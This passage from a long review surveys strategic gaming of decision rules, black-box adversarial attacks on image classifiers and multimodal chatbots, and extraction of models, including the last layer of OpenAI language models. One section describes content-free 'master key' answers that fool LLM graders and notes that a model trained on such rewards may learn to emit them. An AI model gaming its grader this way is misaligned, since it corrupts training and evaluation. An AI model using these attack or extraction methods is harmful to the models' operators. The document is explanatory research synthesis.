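where k_in is the largest number of different starting points from which applicants can reach the same input. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10. If up to five kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same, k_in adds another factor of 5.

The factor with γ comes from people's memory of old rules. For example, a university that used to accept applicants with certificate A may discover that it should ask for certificate B instead. Applicants have time to get only one. If γ = 0.9 and the university has a long history of asking for A, the new rule takes seven rounds to make up more than half of the weighted average. Until then, qualified applicants keep arriving with certificate A and the university rejects them, although it already has the right rule.

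The factor k_in arises because people who misjudge the rule may change their features even when doing so won't get them accepted. Under a published rule, an applicant who cannot pass has no reason to change anything, so the firm sees her true features when it refuses her. If it later learns that she was qualified, it knows what to correct. Under a hidden rule, three kinds of applicant may all change their features to look like a fourth kind and still be refused. If the firm then learns that it made a mistake, it can't tell which kind it should have accepted.

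Shao and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that each factor is sometimes unavoidable. But the proofs use a different construction for each factor, and neither shows that a firm must face both factors multiplied together. A firm can also cap its mistakes in proportion to the number of candidate rules, which helps if there are only a few.

All of these are worst-case limits, and they depend on several assumptions. At least one candidate rule must classify everyone perfectly once people respond to it. The firm must choose its rules without randomising, and applicants must be able to see all the past ones, as they can where universities publish old cutoff scores. When several moves look equally good to an applicant, she must choose the one that is worst for the firm. The firm also has to find out whether the people it refused were qualified. A lender usually doesn't, since somebody who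 never got a loan can neither repay it nor default.

Changing the rule quickly may not help the firm either. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers in which more successful strategies spread. Unqualified borrowers can fake their figures or, with more effort, improve them, and lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict. When lenders can't detect faking well, they tend to become strict, so qualified borrowers have to do more to get a loan. Faster retraining by lenders can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails.

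### The burden on qualified people

Publishing a strategy-robust rule can burden qualified applicants in a way the error rate doesn't measure. With a published bar of 70, the lender makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants who score between 60 and 70 have to raise their scores by 5 points on average to get loans. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues define the social burden as the average effort qualified people need to be accepted. Three-quarters of the qualified applicants already score above 70 and need no increase, so the burden, measured in points, is 1.25. A bar of 60 would reduce it to zero, but the lender would then accept everyone who started at 50 or above.

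A random rule offers one way out of this dilemma. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) cites Braverman and Garg's argument that random rules can serve the decision-maker better than deterministic ones. In the loan example, the lender might publish a chance of approval that rises steadily from zero at a score of 55 to certainty at 65. Each extra point in that range raises an applicant's chance by 10 percentage points. Since she values the loan at 10 points of effort, the expected gain only equals the effort required, and Hardt and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent don't change their scores. Nobody games the rule, and no qualified applicant spends any effort. But the lender makes the wrong decision for about 2.5% of all applicants, and it would have to explain to two people with identical scores why only one of them got a loan.

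A lender can also deliberately give less weight to data that people can manipulate. Firms often retrain on the data their last rule produced until the rule stops changing. According to Shavit and colleagues, Frankel and Kartik proved in 2020 that a firm can be more accurate than this if it can commit to using less of the available information than it would otherwise want to. Such a commitment is hard to keep because the data becomes more useful once it has less weight. If a lender cuts the weight on card utilisation, fewer people borrow from relatives to lower it, and utilisation becomes a better guide to who will repay. The lender is then tempted to raise the weight again, which would bring the gaming back.

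### Publishing several possible rules

A firm can also partly reveal its rule by publishing a set of possible rules that includes the real one, as in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026). People in the paper's model assume the worst case, so they change their input only if they can reach one that every rule in the set would accept.

Hiding only the bar achieves little. Suppose the lender's bar is 65, but it says only that the bar is between 65 and 70. Cautious applicants raise their scores to 70 if they can and otherwise don't try, so those between 55 and 60 don't try even though they could reach 65. As a result, all the qualified applicants pass and no one else does. But the lender could get the same result by publishing a bar of 70. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that for linear rules, uncertainty about the bar alone has the same effect as making every change harder,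 and cannot raise the best accuracy a firm can achieve.

Uncertainty about the weights can be more useful. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Candidates who are good at both would pass either test. A candidate who is good at only one would have to learn the other to be sure of passing, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. The employer can then use a simple test of one skill and still discourage people who lack the other. Each possible rule is a straight line, but the inputs that satisfy all of them can form a region with corners, which lets the firm separate groups that no single straight line could.

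Hikri and Rosenfeld tested the idea on artificial data with two features. An ordinary classifier that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate once the simulated people had responded. A fully disclosed strategy-robust rule reached 88.4%. Publishing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and publishing three raised it to 99.2%. The three-rule version also produced less gaming than the ordinary classifier and a lower social burden than the disclosed strategy-robust rule. However, three straight lines defined who was qualified, so the data suited a set of three rules unusually well. The results show that ambiguity can help, but they are weak evidence of how much it would help on other data.

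The other experiments suggest that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best. On data drawn from normal distributions, accuracy rose as the firm could publish more possible rules, while the social burden first fell and then rose somewhat. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used survey records from Alabama to predict who had a job, and simulated people's responses. Accuracy levelled off once the firm had a certain amount of freedom to be vague, and the firm did not use any freedom beyond that. But when they trained a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, the same as guessing on that data. So a firm that already has a strategy-robust rule should not expect to improve it just by withholding details.

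The benefits depend heavily on people being cautious. If a job candidate is willing to risk preparing for only one topic, an employer who tests only that topic may hire her. Hikri and Rosenfeld also see a role for a regulator, because an unregulated firm could publish a rule together with its opposite. No input satisfies both, so people would have no reason to change their inputs, but they would also learn nothing useful about the rule the firm actually uses.

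### The case for secrecy

Secrecy works best when qualified people can pass without doing anything. Suppose the applicants in the loan example know so little that none of them tries to change her score. The lender can then keep a bar of 60 secret and accept exactly the qualified applicants with no social burden, a combination that no published bar achieves.

This can work even when people aren't completely passive, as long as the lender can predict their mistakes. Suppose their guesses are always 3 points too low. If the lender sets its hidden bar at 60, people guess 57. Those between 47 and 57 raise their scores to 57 and fail, and those between 57 and 60 think they already pass, so exactly the qualified get loans. If the guesses are always 3 points too high, a bar of 67 gives the same result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* proves more generally that a firm that knows how people's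 beliefs depend on its rule can learn a nearly optimal rule from enough data. The paper considers such knowledge unrealistic, because a firm that hides its rule usually can't tell what people believe about it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for tax audits than for loans. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to score tax returns and decide which ones to audit, and doesn't tell people their scores. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe the usual justification, which is that if people knew what attracts an audit, those who didn't fit the description could cheat with little fear of being caught. An honest taxpayer can file without knowing the formula. A wrong guess about it mostly harms people who were planning to cheat, whereas a wrong guess about a lender's standard can keep a qualified borrower from getting a loan.

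Automation strengthens the argument for secrecy in some ways. A judge who notices that every defendant now wears a suit may start to ignore suits. A predictor will keep scoring suits favorably until somebody changes it, and because one predictor can replace many human decision-makers, the same trick works wherever it is used. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge these points. A firm can also limit secrecy to the part of its system that needs it. When the discussion site Reddit made its code public, for example, it kept back a component that protected its voting system from automated accounts.

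But all of this assumes that the rule stays secret. An online calculator that answers unlimited queries would reveal it, and Hardt and colleagues add that regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg object to governments and companies using the threat of gaming as a blanket reason for secrecy. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under fairly narrow conditions. The predictor must rely on proxies only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change those proxies and understand the formula well enough to know which combination of changes will work. The changes must also be worth making. If a trick costs $100 and works half the time, it pays only when the better decision is worth more than $200. Even then, the harm depends on whether people end up with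 decisions they don't deserve.

They take their definition of gaming from *The Algorithm Game* (2018), an article by Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky that distinguishes four strategies: avoidance, altered conduct, obfuscation and false reporting. A gang practises avoidance if it learns that the police are watching its usual meeting place and goes somewhere else. The loan applicant who pays down her card with her brother's money has altered her conduct, and she would be reporting falsely if she invented a higher income. These strategies require different information. Someone avoiding surveillance needs to know where it takes place, while the loan applicant needs to know that utilisation counts.

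Cofone and Strandburg therefore ask what exactly a firm would disclose. They use an imaginary predictor that helps a parole board judge whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime after release. Records stand in for features such as past employment, and the predictor combines the features into a chance of rearrest, which stands in for the risk of violent crime. A prisoner gains nothing by learning that the board uses rearrest as its measure, because she cannot change that choice, but the public can debate whether it is sensible. Telling her which records the predictor used is also fairly safe, since she usually can't alter the database, and she may spot an error. Only information about the features and how they combine would help her much in gaming the predictor, and some features, such as where she lives, may be very hard to change.

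A proxy can also remain informative if it is easier for qualified people to satisfy than for everyone else. Almost anyone who can borrow from a relative can lower their card utilisation for a day, but keeping it low for two years is much easier for someone who lives within their means. A lender that averages utilisation over two years can therefore disclose this with less risk than a lender that looks only at the day of the application. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers can often choose between hiding a weak proxy and finding a better one. Secrecy may be cheaper for the firm even when better proxies would be better for society.

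The claim about complexity is the weakest part of their argument. They expect predictors with many features to resist gaming because people would have to understand a complicated formula and coordinate many changes. This is plausible for an applicant who has only a published description. But a broker with black-box access can search for changes that work without having to understand the formula, and may need to change only one feature, as Lowd and Meek show for linear rules.

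Disclosing a decision rule can also lead people to improve instead of gaming it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that offers a discount to people who take a driving course. If the course makes people drive better, the insurer pays for fewer accidents, and taking the course still predicts fewer accidents. The insurer may not know whether the course works, but they show that under their assumptions it can find out by publishing different rules to different groups of customers and comparing their outcomes. A secret rule gives customers nothing to respond to, so the insurer cannot learn this way.

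### What simulated applicants cannot show

The results of a simulation can be very sensitive to how the researcher programs applicants to behave. In the model, the applicants who guessed 67 when the bar was 70 stop at exactly 67, which is why their small misjudgment led the lender to wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. A real person who is unsure of the bar might aim 5 points higher to be safe. If everyone did so, those who started at 62 or above would reach 72 and pass, and the lender would wrongly refuse only 2%. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* suggests studying more nuanced attitudes to risk in future work.

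The share of people who respond at all matters even more. Suppose the lender publishes its bar, but only one applicant in five responds. A bar of 70 then wrongly refuses the four-fifths of applicants scoring between 60 and 70 who did not know they had to raise their scores, or 8% of all applicants. A bar of 60 wrongly accepts the one-fifth of applicants scoring between 50 and 60 who game it, or 2%. The strategy-robust bar of 70 does better only if more than half of the applicants respond. Shavit and colleagues let only a fraction of people game the rule, and Hikri and Rosenfeld set the cost of moving in their employment experiment so that roughly 10% to 40% of people moved. Neither choice measures how a lender's own applicants would respond to a disclosure, or what their response would cost the lender.

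## Experiments on finding inputs that get a chosen output

Experiments on evasion need fewer assumptions about how people behave than simulations of applicants do, because the researcher plays the attacker and sends inputs to a trained predictor. Most of these experiments use images. The researcher starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and looks for a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. A limit ε on the size of the change prevents the researcher from submitting a different picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 lets each pixel value change by up to 5% of the full range.

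An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label chosen beforehand. The two are the same for a lender that only approves or refuses, because only one label is wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand classes, targeted attacks are much harder.

*BlackboxBench* (2023) compares black-box attacks and sorts them by what the attacker relies on. In some, the attacker finds inputs that work on a substitute model and uses them against the target. In the others, the attacker searches for inputs using the target's outputs, which may be scores or only labels.

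### Preparing inputs on a substitute model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a neural network without knowing its design or parameters. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers. The resulting network gave them only a label for each image they submitted.

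To train their substitute, the researchers began with 150 other digits and had MetaMind's classifier label them. They then shifted each image in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, had the classifier label the shifted images, and retrained the substitute on the larger set. Repeating these steps concentrated the queries where the decision was likely to change. Querying with random noise had not worked, probably because it looks nothing like a digit. After six rounds, the substitute labelled 81% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. The researchers used the substitute to alter 10,000 digits, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them.

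Papernot and colleagues trained another substitute from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, doubling the set six times to make 6,400 queries. The substitute was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of the digits altered using it. The researchers also trained digit classifiers on services run by Amazon and Google. With a logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries to each service, they got Amazon's classifier to mislabel 96.19% of altered digits and Google's to mislabel 88.94%.

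The images were small and grey, and the researchers let each pixel change by up to 0.3, which is a large change even if people could still read the digits. They also attacked classifiers made for their own accounts, not ones that Amazon or Google used to make decisions. The experiments show that hiding a model's parameters and scores doesn't prevent evasion, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against other predictors.

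Transfer works best when the attacker trains his substitute the same way the operator trained the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, whose training data included manipulated images. Against an ordinary classifier, one transfer attack succeeded 49% of the time with an ordinary substitute but only 18% with an adversarially trained one. Against a strongly defended classifier, the attack succeeded 0.5% of the time with the ordinary substitute and 8% with the adversarially trained one. An attacker who doesn't know how the operator trained the target may therefore choose the wrong substitute.

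Researchers now use transfer against chatbots that accept images. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that 67% of its manipulated images fooled Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in some way, but only 26% produced the content the attacker had chosen. The figures for an earlier attack were 52% and 7%. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an attack on four small OpenAI models by asking them whether manipulated pairs of images and captions matched. The attack succeeded on about 72% of pairs with the two GPT-4.1 models, but on only 35% and 50% with the two from the GPT-5 series.

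Newer models can still fail. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, mistook an altered picture of a panda for a dog. The researchers submitted the pictures through the ordinary browser interfaces. They chose which examples to show, so the examples don't measure how often the models fail.

### Searching with the target's scores

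An attacker who can see scores doesn't need a substitute. He can change one value at a time, as the observer did with the loan calculator. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so testing each one once would take over 150,000 queries before the attacker made any progress. Early score-based attacks therefore tested random combinations of changes and estimated the best direction from the results, but this still took many queries.

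*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use this estimate. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.70 and its second choice, "wolf", 0.20. The attacker shifts the colour of a randomly placed square within the permitted limit and resubmits the picture. If the scores are now 0.66 and 0.23, the lead of "dog" over "wolf" has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.43, so he keeps the change. If the lead has grown, he discards the change and tries another square. He uses smaller squares as the search goes on, and succeeds once "dog" no longer has the highest score.

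The researchers tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per photograph. The attack failed on no more than 0.3% of the photographs. Successful attacks took 197 queries on average against the first classifier, 73 against the second and 31 against the third. The median for the third was one query, because the vertical stripes that every attack starts with were usually enough.

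Much of this efficiency comes from altering square patches. When the researchers altered scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries for the second classifier rose from 73 to as many as 401. Image classifiers of this type pass small filters over neighbouring pixels, and a solid patch can change every pixel a filter covers. An attacker who knows the type of model can therefore save many queries without knowing any of its parameters.

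The averages leave out failed attacks, which matters when failures are common. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version that limits the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. Against the first classifier, it failed on 7.1% of photographs, and its successful attacks took 1,100 queries on average. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a newer attack, counts each failed attack as using the query limit. By that method, the average would be about 1,730 queries (0.929 × 1,100 + 0.071 × 10,000).

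### Following the boundary when only labels are returned

When an attacker can see only the classifier's label, most small changes to a photograph don't change what he sees. He therefore starts with an input that the classifier already gets wrong. In the Boundary Attack, an early method of this kind, he takes random steps from a badly distorted picture towards the original, keeping each step only if the label is still wrong.

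Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) use the discarded steps too in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. The attacker first bisects between the distorted picture and the original until he is very close to the decision boundary. He then submits 100 or more copies of the resulting picture, each changed slightly in a random direction. He adds up the directions that kept the label wrong and subtracts those that made it right. The total points roughly straight away from the boundary, so he takes a step that way. He then bisects back towards the original, which usually brings him to a closer point on the boundary, and repeats the process.

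Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median size of the change, measured as the largest change to any pixel value, after a given number of queries.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

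After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had reduced the change to about 6% of the brightness range, while the Boundary Attack still needed 26%. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the change was larger even after 20,000 queries than the one an untargeted attack needed after 1,000.

The time needed for 20,000 queries depends on the service's rate limit. Chen and colleagues mention a limit of 1,800 requests per minute at Google's image service, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes there. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) cites a limit of 20 per minute for free accounts at Microsoft's face-recognition service, where they would take nearly 17 hours.

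Later attacks need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose the starting pattern from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the photograph, which takes no queries. The attacker then reverses the pattern one block at a time, swapping brightening and darkening, and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer. With ε = 0.05, this changed the label of 55% of 200 ImageNet photographs within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and all within 3,000. The researchers also report that attacks on commercial image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga took only 10 to 20 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how many queries an attacker would need to get a particular wrong label.

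Their comparison with older attacks is less convincing. In their tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on 21% of photographs after 5,000 queries. But Chen and colleagues had found a median change of 0.017 after the same number of queries on a classifier of the same design, so more than half of those attacks were well within the limit of 0.05. Differences in the photographs or settings could explain part of the gap. Researchers who propose a new attack also have little reason to tune the old ones carefully.

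### Getting high marks from a language-model grader

Some predictors are language models that grade text. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes graders that give an answer a score or a label, rank several answers, or choose the best one. Developers use them to compare language models and as reward models, whose grades determine what another model learns during training.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) tested graders with four kinds of dummy answer. The correct kind was copied from the reference list, and the three wrong kinds were "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question. Some graders marked all four kinds properly, but others, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted a significant number of the wrong ones. Llama-2 70B had agreed fairly well with human graders on ordinary answers, so a check against human marks would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suspect that graders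 are better at rejecting a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong author's name, because they can compare it with the reference.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined this failure in more capable models. The researchers submitted ten content-free answers, which they called "master keys", and counted how often each grader accepted them as correct. Punctuation alone, such as a colon, fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. The words "Thought process:" alone fooled two large open models, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 60% to 90% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet was also vulnerable.

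Fooling the grader is in one respect easier than fooling an image classifier. An attacker usually has to work out a new pattern for each photograph, but the same two words can earn marks on many questions, and someone who has read about them needs no queries. When the grader serves as a reward model, the model being trained may also produce such phrases by chance, then produce them more often because they earn marks.

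The researchers also trained their own graders, which accepted these answers much less often than general-purpose models did. An adaptive attacker would look for phrases other than the ten the researchers tested. The failure rates describe models available in mid-2025, and all the general-purpose graders named here now have successors. A developer who uses a newer model as a grader can easily repeat the test by submitting empty answers and counting how many pass.

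### Inputs that still have to work

An attacker who manipulates a photograph succeeds once the classifier mislabels it. A fraudulent email must also persuade someone to click on a working link, and a malicious program must still run. Random edits to a program's instructions usually break it, but adding data that the program never uses does not. The attacker can therefore make only some of the changes that would help him, and he has to check both that each version still works and that it gets past the predictor. Published query counts include only the checks against the predictor.

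Applications have similar constraints. The applicant from the loan example scored 360 and needed 420. A search that treats the three features as freely adjustable might return $10,000 more income, two more years at the same address and a 7-point fall in utilisation, which together add 20 + 20 + 21 = 61 points. No single change is large, but she can't add two years at her address by Friday, and the lender may ask for payslips. She therefore has to rely on utilisation alone and lower it by 20 points.

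Image attacks also benefit from the large number of values they can alter. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 values in a photograph a weight of 0.001. Changing one value by 0.05 moves the score by only 0.00005, but changing all of them by 0.05 in the direction that helps the attacker moves it by about 7.5. An applicant filling in a form with a dozen fields can't add up thousands of tiny changes this way.

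However, she doesn't have to keep her changes tiny. Image attacks use tiny changes so that the altered picture still looks like the original, but the lender has never seen her original form and has no reason to object when utilisation is 40% rather than 60%. Success rates on photographs could therefore be higher or lower than those on loan applications.

The inputs an attacker can use also depend on what happens after the prediction. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera has to wear whatever alters their appearance, so *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* uses a patch designed to look wearable. An exam answer that consists only of a colon can pass only if no person reads it.

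### What attack benchmarks measure

A successful attack proves that some input fools the predictor, and the number of queries it used is an upper limit on the number needed to find one. A failed attack is less conclusive, because such an input may exist even though the search didn't find it. Djilani and colleagues ran the Square Attack, a black-box method, on an adversarially trained classifier, and it succeeded on 16% of images. AutoAttack, a set of attacks usually run with full access to the model, succeeded on 44%, so suitable changes existed for many of the images on which the Square Attack failed.

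The results depend at least as much on the target as on the attack. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. Three of the newest attacks succeeded on 81% to 90% of photographs when the target was an ordinary classifier. None of the 13 reached 17% against an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. The researchers complain that most work on black-box attacks still uses undefended targets and generous limits. The Square Attack experiments and those of Liu and colleagues used a limit of 0.05, about three times as large as theirs.

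No benchmark measures how often people attack a predictor, because the researcher attacks every time. The harm to an operator depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss from each success. If an attack works 90% of the time, ten attempts cause about nine wrong decisions and ten thousand cause about nine thousand, but the experiment measures only the success rate. The number of attempts depends on what a better output is worth and whether there is an easier way to get it. For example, an applicant who can get it with a brother's help would have no use for an attack that took even ten queries.

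## Experiments on copying a model from its answers

A broker who copies the lender's model can use the copy to prepare every client's application instead of sending the lender new queries for each one. Researchers have copied models ranging from small decision trees to parts of commercial language models, but few of their experiments measure how much a copy helps someone game the original.

### Accuracy, fidelity and parameters

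Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort attacks by what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a copy that does the original's job well. For example, a rival lender might want to predict repayment without collecting years of records. If the attacker wants fidelity, the copy has to give the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. In the extreme case the two models agree on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence. An attacker who wants the parameters themselves can get no closer than this from queries, because different parameters can produce identical outputs.

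Fidelity matters most to someone who wants to prepare manipulated inputs offline. Suppose the lender's model has wrongly learned to favour anyone who lists a second phone number. The rival lender would prefer that his copy not have this mistake, but the broker needs his copy to reproduce it, because his clients can exploit it. He also needs the copy to make few mistakes of its own, since an application that exploits an error found only in the copy will fail when he submits it.

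High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If the original and the copy are each right about 90% of applicants, they always agree if they are wrong about the same 10%, but agree only 80% of the time if they are wrong about entirely different people.

Measured fidelity also depends on which inputs the researcher uses to test the copy. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree that detected spam, one version of the copy matched the original on 100% of random combinations of feature values, which rarely resemble emails, but on only 87% of real test emails.

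### Copying models on BigML and Amazon

BigML and Amazon offered services on which customers could upload data, train a model and query it. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on both services, then tried to copy the models from their answers.

The BigML model was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether the applicant's income is above a certain level. The results lead to an end point, called a leaf, with a decision and a confidence value. Few leaves have exactly the same confidence value, so the value usually identifies the leaf. The researchers changed one feature at a time, and whenever the confidence value changed, they knew that the input had crossed one of the tree's thresholds. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, which let them uncover the tree's tests from the top down. They recovered a 26-leaf tree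 trained on German credit records in about ten minutes, using 1,150 queries, compared with 1,722 when they didn't leave features blank.

Fingerprints work less well when many leaves share the same one. Another tree, trained on a survey of how Americans like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 different fingerprints. The copy agreed with the original on 92% of test cases when every input had to be complete, and on all of them after 4,013 queries when features could be left blank.

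Amazon used logistic regression, so the researchers could solve equations for the weights. By default, Amazon first sorted each numerical feature into bins, so the researchers also had to find the edges of the bins. Copying a model that predicted people's income still took only 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost 7 cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

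Tramèr and colleagues then tested what would happen if a service returned only the predicted label, without confidence values. They ran these tests on models they had trained themselves. In most cases, they copied a model by training a new one on the labels. The table gives average numbers of queries.

| Original model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
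|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Withholding the values multiplied the number of queries needed by between 20 and 100, but at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, even 108,200 queries would cost only about $11. The researchers did not try to copy decision trees from labels alone, and they expected retraining to work badly on them. The neural network was tiny by current standards, so the table is a poor guide to how many queries a large one would take.

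### Why trained copies of neural networks disagree with the original

An attacker who already has suitable data may need very few queries to make an accurate copy. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 95.75% of test photographs correctly. They gave the attacker the same photographs without their labels. He asked the classifier to label 250 of them, then used a training method that also learns from unlabelled examples to make a copy that was 88% accurate. Ordinary training on 4,000 labelled photographs gave a copy that was 86.5% accurate. A broker with a large file of old applications could benefit in the same way.

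High fidelity is much harder to achieve by training. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data end with somewhat different decision boundaries. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the original's training except the random choices. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures, but on only 67% of pictures manipulated to cause errors and 60% of random noise. Even when the copies used the same random choices as the original, agreement on manipulated pictures rose only to 74%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations.

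*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports the 93.4% as the highest fidelity any copy reached in that study, but it is not a general ceiling. Jagielski and colleagues' own copies of a house-number classifier reached 97.6%, and most of Tramèr and colleagues' copies of small models did better still. The drop on manipulated pictures is more relevant to gaming, since those are the inputs an attacker cares about. However, the researchers made these pictures using the original model, whereas an attacker would make them using his copy. The 67% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker's pictures would fool the original.

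Jagielski and colleagues made much more faithful copies of networks with a single hidden layer by calculating the weights from kinks in the network's output. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the original for all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the copy took about 1.2 million queries and gave a different label for two of the images. The attack needs the network's raw scores at 64-bit precision, and it fails if the operator returns only labels or adds noise to the scores. Even when the original is small, a nearly exact copy can take over a million queries, while an accurate one can take a few hundred.

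### The last layer of a commercial language model

Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. Their input is text, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts to look for a kink, and they contain many components that the methods for ReLU networks can't handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover just the last layer.

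A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to get z = Wg, a list of scores with one for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the scores are far from independent.

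For example, suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its four scores are the first hidden number, the second hidden number, their sum, and twice the first minus the second. A prompt with hidden state (1, 2) produces the scores (1, 2, 3, 0), and a prompt with hidden state (3, 1) produces (3, 1, 4, 5). A third prompt produces (5, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every other list is also a combination of the first two, so an observer who sees only the scores can conclude that the hidden width is 2. In general, the lists from a model with hidden width h all lie in a subspace with h dimensions, even though each list contains one score for every token.

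The same lists reveal the last layer up to a linear transformation. The observer knows which combinations of scores are possible, but not which hidden numbers the model uses to produce them. If someone doubled the first hidden number and halved the weights that multiply it, every score would stay the same.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The researchers instead used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how far the lists spread out in each direction, and looked for where the spread drops sharply. In five of six cases on open models of known width, the answer was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 dimensions.

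No commercial service returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a feature called logit bias. The researchers could work out the full list a few tokens at a time by raising different tokens into the top five. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models available in January 2024.

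| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices in the table describe the interfaces as they were in early 2024. Carlini and colleagues suggest, among other changes, refusing queries that both use logit bias and ask for probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination.

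The researchers see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which reports the same weakness, argues that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. It adds that the weakness can benefit customers, who can use the scores to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to recover the layers below. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that much of the information about those layers never reaches the output. In a toy model whose inputs varied in only a few directions, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without changing any output. Someone trying to game a predictor doesn't need to know such weights, because they don't affect its decisions. But Khilar has no proof for realistic models,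 in which most weights may well affect the output.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

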